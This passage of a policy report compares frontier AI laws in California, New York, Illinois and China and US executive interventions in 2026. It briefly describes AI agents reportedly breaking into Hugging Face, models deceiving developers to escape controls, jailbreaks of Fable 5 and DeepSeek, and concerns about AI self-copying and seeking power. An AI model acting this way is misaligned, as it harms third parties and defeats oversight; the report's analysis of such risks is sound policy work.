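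The report recommended that developers disclose their models' risks and how they address those risks. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because the industry had known that smoking causes lung cancer and hidden it. AI companies likewise know more about their models than anyone else, so outsiders depend on what they reveal. The report also supported independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It advised legislators to consider the risk a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines, and to make it possible to replace a threshold altogether.

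### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

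A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to explain, among other things:

- which capability thresholds the company uses and how it tests for them
- what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- how it uses outside evaluators
- how it protects unreleased models against theft
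- how it handles the risk that a model used internally gets around its controls

The company reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outsiders were involved in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

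Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after they discover it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that causes death or injury
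- a model's deception of its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk

The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments narrowed it so much that Winshell doubts its value (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025). An engineer outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects only reports of lawbreaking. The engineer might have no protection when reporting a serious danger that breaks no law.

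Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the disclosure duties, for up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenues above $500 million. Earlier drafts allowed penalties of $10 million, required independent audits from 2030, and protected contractors who reported dangers. Legislators removed all three provisions to meet objections to the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

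### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version included a ban like SB 1047's on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace most of it with California's text. She signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it.

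The amended act drops the ban and uses California's two thresholds. It caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. It is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must describe their safety measures "in detail", while SB 53 requires them to describe their "approach", and they have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise developers, and the large ones will fund it. California has no office dedicated to frontier developers.

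By June 2026, Illinois had approved its own law, SB 315, which requires developers to have an outsider evaluate them. California and New York had both removed this requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Compulsory |
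| Who has duties | Developers | Developers | Developers and outside evaluators |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle critical risks | No | Yes |

New York's act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down, a requirement that was one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. Congress could override all three with a federal law.

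### California's auditing laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate and regulate independent verification organisations, after judging whether they have the expertise and methods to evaluate AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who must be objective and independent of the companies they assess.

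If the state approves auditors, it can turn away lenient or incompetent firms, much as Brundage and colleagues propose. But the criteria may not arrive until two years after SB 53 took effect, and SB 53 does not require developers to use an outside evaluator.

### The first year

The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported to California. State law exempts the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027.

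The published documents have already led to one accusation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity. The group said this level required safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that high cyber risk alone did not require those safeguards. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

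The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models triggered no disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One reason is that SB 53's first three kinds of incident don't include an agent breaking into another company without injuring anyone or causing enormous damage, and the fourth requires the agent to deceive its own developer. An earlier draft of SB 53 included some incidents that did no actual harm. SB 1047 might have covered the attack, because it would have counted a model acting on its own without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener called the gap in SB 53 a mistake, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

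The next month OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might be partly an attempt to hold back competitors. Altman's call for licences in 2023 had raised the same suspicion. Still, the change would close a gap in the law and would also bind OpenAI.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*, 2026). *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing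 and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The suit also alleges deceptive safety claims and a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). A court would judge the nuisance claim by a standard that OpenAI did not write. No penalty under SB 53 had been reported by early December.

### Disclosure or approval?

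Under SB 53 a developer must follow its plan, but it chooses how strict the plan is. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Suppose one company promises not to release a model that can help make a biological weapon until certain safeguards are working, while another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both release such a model without the safeguards, only the first has broken its plan. A careful lawyer would advise the first company to copy the second's wording. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on this kind of ambiguity.

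SB 53 also lets a developer loosen a promise it has already made, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons. Anthropic made this sort of change in February 2026, when it dropped its general commitment to pause.

Supporters of disclosure reply that publication makes a weak plan visible to customers, journalists and legislators, who can compare the two companies' promises. Employees can also report a company that ignores its promises. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report, and OpenAI had to defend its wording in public. Standard reports also make it easier to see what companies leave out. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

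Unlike approval, disclosure can start without an agreed standard of safety, and it collects evidence for stricter rules. It places little burden on large developers, since most of them had already written frameworks, and it does not delay harmless models while an agency decides. Legislators could also get it passed. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed and the more modest ones became law.

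How much disclosure achieves depends on what readers can see and do. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, and the public gets only summaries of the risk assessments. Readers cannot sue over a weak plan, and under SB 53 the attorney general cannot fine a company merely for having one. Publicity works best on harms that build up slowly, as those of smoking did, because people have time to react. If a model could help cause a catastrophe soon after release, even an accurate report published the same day may come too late.

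From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year on whether to change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. Attorney General Bonta and a state senator want to go further with a bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

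## China's filing system for AI services

The laws in Europe, California and New York let a developer release a model without an official's consent. In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which can delay the launch until it is satisfied. The CAC has cleared more than a thousand services since 2023. It mainly checks a model's output, especially on politics, and pays much less attention to the dangerous abilities that the American licensing proposals were meant to address.

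### Which services need clearance

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven Chinese central government agencies issued that July. The Measures took effect on 15 August and apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. Companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

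Article 17 adds a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but officials apply it to ordinary public chatbots and image generators. The rule has no compute or capability threshold, so a small consumer chatbot needs clearance, while a frontier model that a company uses only internally does not.

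If a provider breaks the rules, regulators can warn it, order corrections or suspend the service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. The CAC can also ask other authorities to take technical measures against a foreign service that does not comply.

### How filing became a licence

Article 17 does not say that a company must wait for approval. It borrows the filing procedure from China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launch to file. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, interviewed Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024 and found that regulators had added a much stricter procedure for generative AI:

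1. The company enters its algorithm in the ordinary registry, which is largely a formality.
2. If the service is open to the public, the company makes a second filing about the model. It submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the CAC's provincial office accounts for testing the model before launch. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and submits it again, sometimes several times.
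4. Once the model passes, the provincial office publishes the filing, and the national CAC adds it to a list that it updates periodically.

The lawyers disagreed about some details, such as whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the documents to Beijing. Some said the CAC had hired outside firms to do the testing.

An app that calls a model already on the list needs only a local registration. A company that fine-tunes a model or runs its own copy has to make the full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* by the compliance firm AppInChina. Either way, the service must show users which model it runs on and the filing or registration number.

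Experts have disagreed about whether to call this a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Sheehan's description fits the lawyers' accounts better for a company with its own public model, since officials test the model before launch and can keep it offline.

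### What a company must show

The test comes from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information
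- nine kinds of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, sex, age or health
- five commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breach of privacy
- two failures of accuracy or usefulness, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information

The company writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. It updates them at least once a month. It also prepares two sets of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse to answer, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs".

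Suppose a company wants to launch a general chatbot and tests it on the smallest samples the standard allows:

| What the company tests | Sample | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 930 acceptable (93%): pass |
| The model refuses what it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 291 refused (97%): pass |
| The model answers what it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 24 refused (8%): fail |

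This company has probably made its filter too strict. It has to loosen the filter until the model refuses no more than 15 of the 300 legitimate questions, while still refusing at least 285 of the questions it should refuse. A chatbot that avoids every political subject would fail, so the company has to teach the model acceptable answers about politics.

The company must also check the answers both by hand and with software, and at least 90% must pass each check. It may not use a source for training data if more than 5% of the source's material is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the filtered training data, at least 96% must be acceptable.

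The 90% pass mark is an average over all the risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could get all 25 wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points. Officials who test the model themselves may well notice such a weakness, but the pass mark would not reveal it. CSET, which translated the standard, also doubts that the authorities can enforce its strictest requirements, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new versions quickly.

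### Approvals, waits and refusals

The CAC cleared more than 40 models in the first six months, according to The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles*, and 190 by August 2024. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, including 446 added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it had reached 1,245, with a further 955 local registrations of apps built on filed models, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

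The CAC publishes only successful applications, so nobody outside the government knows how many failed. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that a company cannot really fail, since it can always change its model and try again. An unsuccessful applicant may therefore go through repeated tests for a long time without ever being refused. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The rest were not necessarily rejected, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

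Evidence on waiting times is also thin. Sheehan (2026) recalls in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that some companies waited several months in the early days. *CAC Filing System* (2026), by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, estimates three to six months for a full filing but does not show how it reached that figure.

Apple had to wait much longer. In February 2025 it agreed to use Alibaba's Qwen model for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in China. The features appeared there by mistake in March 2026, before the CAC had cleared them (The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*). The regulator registered Apple's service that July, 17 months after the Alibaba deal (MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026)). In mid-October the features had still not reached users in mainland China (Tate's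 *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026)).

The delay may have had little to do with safety. The Financial Times, relayed by iClarified, reported in 2025 that the partnership was under extra scrutiny because of trade tensions with the United States. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the regulator, so slow officials can keep a company in Apple's position from launching. OpenAI's plan for American testing would let a company launch even if officials were slow.

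The authorities also act against products already online. In the first phase of a campaign reported in July 2026, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That figure does not show how many had skipped the filing.

### Dangerous capabilities

The 31 risks do not include a separate category for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or for models that escape human control. The entries on terrorism and national security could cover some answers about weapons, but the test examines only what a model says to an ordinary user. A 90% pass mark would be far too low for such dangers, because a single accurate answer could be enough to help an attacker.

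The Chinese standard seems to leave a lot open. In an example from July 2026, the newsletter AI Under Heaven reported that Britain's AISI could get around the cyber misuse safeguards of DeepSeek, which had helped write the standard, just by asking again.

Chinese officials do take these dangers seriously in other documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to a safety framework prepared under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. The framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. A second version, in September 2025, added the prevention of loss of control as a principle. It also covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse and the spread of open models, according to a summary of Carnegie's analysis on Longterm Wiki. In September 2026 a committee that writes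 China's cybersecurity standards published a third version, and the CAC drew attention to the risks of AI in biology, according to Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter on AI safety in China (2026).

China has begun to add more specific rules. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models that addresses problems such as data leaks and invented facts, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). By November the government was preparing standards that would run from development to deployment but had not announced a date for them, according to AiSeek's *China prepares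 AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report.

None of these documents has yet added a published pass mark for dangerous capabilities to the filing. China would find such a test easier to introduce than most countries would, because companies already bring their models to the regulator before launch, and Sheehan thinks years of testing have taught officials a good deal about the technology. But the filing happens after training and does not cover internal use, so it would not prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

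### Whether clearance held developers back

Sheehan says that the testing requirements slowed the first Chinese launches, and that some companies gave up generative AI for industrial applications. Yet China's best models, far behind their American rivals when the Measures took effect in 2023, had largely caught up by early 2025. He does not credit regulation for this, because he thinks researchers, capital and computing power matter much more. He thinks American companies have since regained some of their lead because they have more money and chips, and that China limited the damage from regulation by issuing narrow rules quickly and revising them often.

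This is good evidence that a country can require clearance for consumer chatbots and still produce strong AI companies. It does not show whether the requirement held companies back, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without it, and companies that changed their plans do not appear in the list of successful filings. The largest developers could probably handle the tests and delays more easily than a start-up could.

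The experience provides even less evidence about a licence for training. Chinese developers could train a model, test it and use it internally while they waited for permission to offer it to the public. A training licence of the kind Anderljung and colleagues described would have stopped them much earlier.

Companies that sell only to other businesses face fewer requirements, at least on paper, because the Measures apply to services for the public. Bit Wise expected some developers to focus on business customers or launch abroad first for this reason. But the boundary between public and business services is unclear. The Measures count a company that provides its model through an API as a service provider, and people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials had asked for filings even for some products meant only for businesses.

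The system is poorly suited to open-weight models. The Measures regulate services and do not mention the publication of a model's weights, so a developer that only posts a model for download appears to need no clearance. Anyone who uses the model to run a public chatbot in China has to file. People abroad can use the model without a Chinese check and can remove its safeguards. President Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in July 2026, but Chinese experts and officials have also been debating its risks.

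The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 could close part of this gap. The draft covers 23 AI technologies and would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not when foreigners use the model through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing procedure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. A Chinese developer might then need permission to release some new models abroad, but the controls would aim to protect national security and keep core technology in China. The draft does not make permission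 depend on a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

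## The White House and the release of models in 2026

Chinese regulators turned a filing rule into something close to a licence by withholding acceptance of filings. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration gained similar power over American releases, although it opposed AI regulation and had just said in writing that it was not creating a licence. In June it forced two of Anthropic's models offline and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own. In August it finished a framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. In September it signed an agreement under which the companies largely police themselves.

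### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

The change began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The company argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Instead, it gave selected companies access for defensive security work under the name Project Glasswing.

Officials then argued for weeks about how strict the government's response should be. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May would have given agencies up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days. The order President Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

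Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One is a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

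- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- choose those partners together with the government

The threshold is based only on cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Developers also cannot easily predict whether a model will meet the threshold, because the benchmark is secret and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". By contrast, Biden's 2023 order had a public compute threshold that any company could check.

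The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners. The order does not specify how long the developer should then wait before releasing it to everyone else, so a developer could follow the framework exactly and still not know when it could do so.

The same section says that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lawyers at the firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*) found no penalty for companies that stay out, but thought that staying out might put them at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part in a voluntary scheme, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

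### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government did not publish the directive, so its terms are known mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An unnamed US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

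The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners in the United States and cut off Americans abroad. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for all customers, while its older models stayed online.

The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company, by private letter, that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter was broader than any before it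 because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The Commerce Department's later letter withdrawing the controls supports this reading. The department wrote that "a license is no longer required" for exports of the models, including "deemed" exports, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, a company makes a deemed export when it gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's own staff.

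### What the government was worried about

Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the letter gave no specific reason and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. On 30 June the company published a fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

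Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's own weaker models.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But the government has published no evidence against it, and Sexton later wrote in a memo for Third Way that officials had also not found Fable 5 more dangerous than its rivals. A stronger case for the directive rests on the underlying model, which Anthropic itself described as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. If one set of prompts could get past Fable's safeguards, officials might reasonably have feared that a better set would give the public the full abilities of Mythos. Without the government's reasons, outsiders cannot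 judge whether three days of public access justified that fear.

Testing before launch had not protected Anthropic. The company says that the US government, Britain's AISI and several private groups together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and that none found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also says it warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no developer could release any model.

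There was no agreed way to settle the point, so Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon method would score very low on the first criterion, because an attacker could get the same help from models already on the market.

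### The terms of Anthropic's return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. This made the model less useful to customers, in exchange for protection against a technique that Anthropic said revealed nothing special. Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

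The company also made four commitments. It would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry. The first commitment goes further than the executive order because it is not limited to cyber ability and mentions no 30-day maximum.

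Anthropic presented these as its own proposals, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick treated the company's arrangement with his department as a set of commitments. In a letter seen by Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, he reserved the right to reconsider "reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic could sell its models again, but some of the conditions were not in any statute or published rule.

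In a brief public explanation on X, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). He did not say which interests he meant, and he seems to have used "alignment" more broadly than AI researchers do.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is fighting in court. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration and co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, could not tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic or was "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought the company had invited the directive by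 advertising how dangerous its model was. The treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation.

### GPT-5.6 waits for clearance

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

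The next day, OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that, at the government's request, it was starting with a limited preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems.

Other details come from leaks and unnamed sources. Quartz (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. That gives officials more power than OpenAI's public wording does, since a company can share a list of customers without asking for approval. The single source behind the Axios report also said that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model, and that officials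 stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

The results of OpenAI's own tests were less alarming. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. It therefore stayed below the Critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. The company had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The framework allowed OpenAI to release the model, but the White House still asked it to wait.

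On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared the model, again citing an unnamed source. OpenAI then said the government had given it the go-ahead, and launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). The government published no test results and no criteria for its decision.

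### The framework nobody could read

Both interventions came before the agencies had written the executive order's framework, which was due on 1 August and finished early that month. With a published framework, developers would have known which models needed a review and when the review would end. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

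The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had already come up in September, when the White House asked for US officials to review new models before AISI tested them. That request suggests the government expected to review new models routinely.

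Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed benchmark of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Neither reason applies to a deadline, a list of the agencies involved or a right to appeal. Despite its control over speech, China's regulator publishes the 31 risks it tests for and the pass marks.

### The White House Accord

After a summer of break-ins by AI agents, the administration turned to the companies' own controls. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

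Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure it does not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
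4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

The first layer begins in training, so it covers dangers, such as the attack on Hugging Face, that delaying the public launch does not address. But none of the four layers gives the government a model to test or sets a level of risk at which the company must stop.

The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said that frontier models were too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused them. His claim about inspection is hard to reconcile with the Accord's requirement for outside auditors, and his own administration had spent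 much of the summer inspecting models.

The signatories also disagreed about how much they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord itself says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

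A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was charged with carrying out the Accord and adopted its charter in October (Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), it had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and one of its aims was to prevent overregulation. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. One of the vice chairs, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, had publicly attacked Anthropic during its dispute with the military.

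On 3 December the task force met the six companies and announced the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

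Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The order of the existing deadlines is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would check. Since these are the company's own internal standards, an auditor could find that a company fully complies with a weak standard. New York and California require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but the deadlines do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

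### Licensing without a statute

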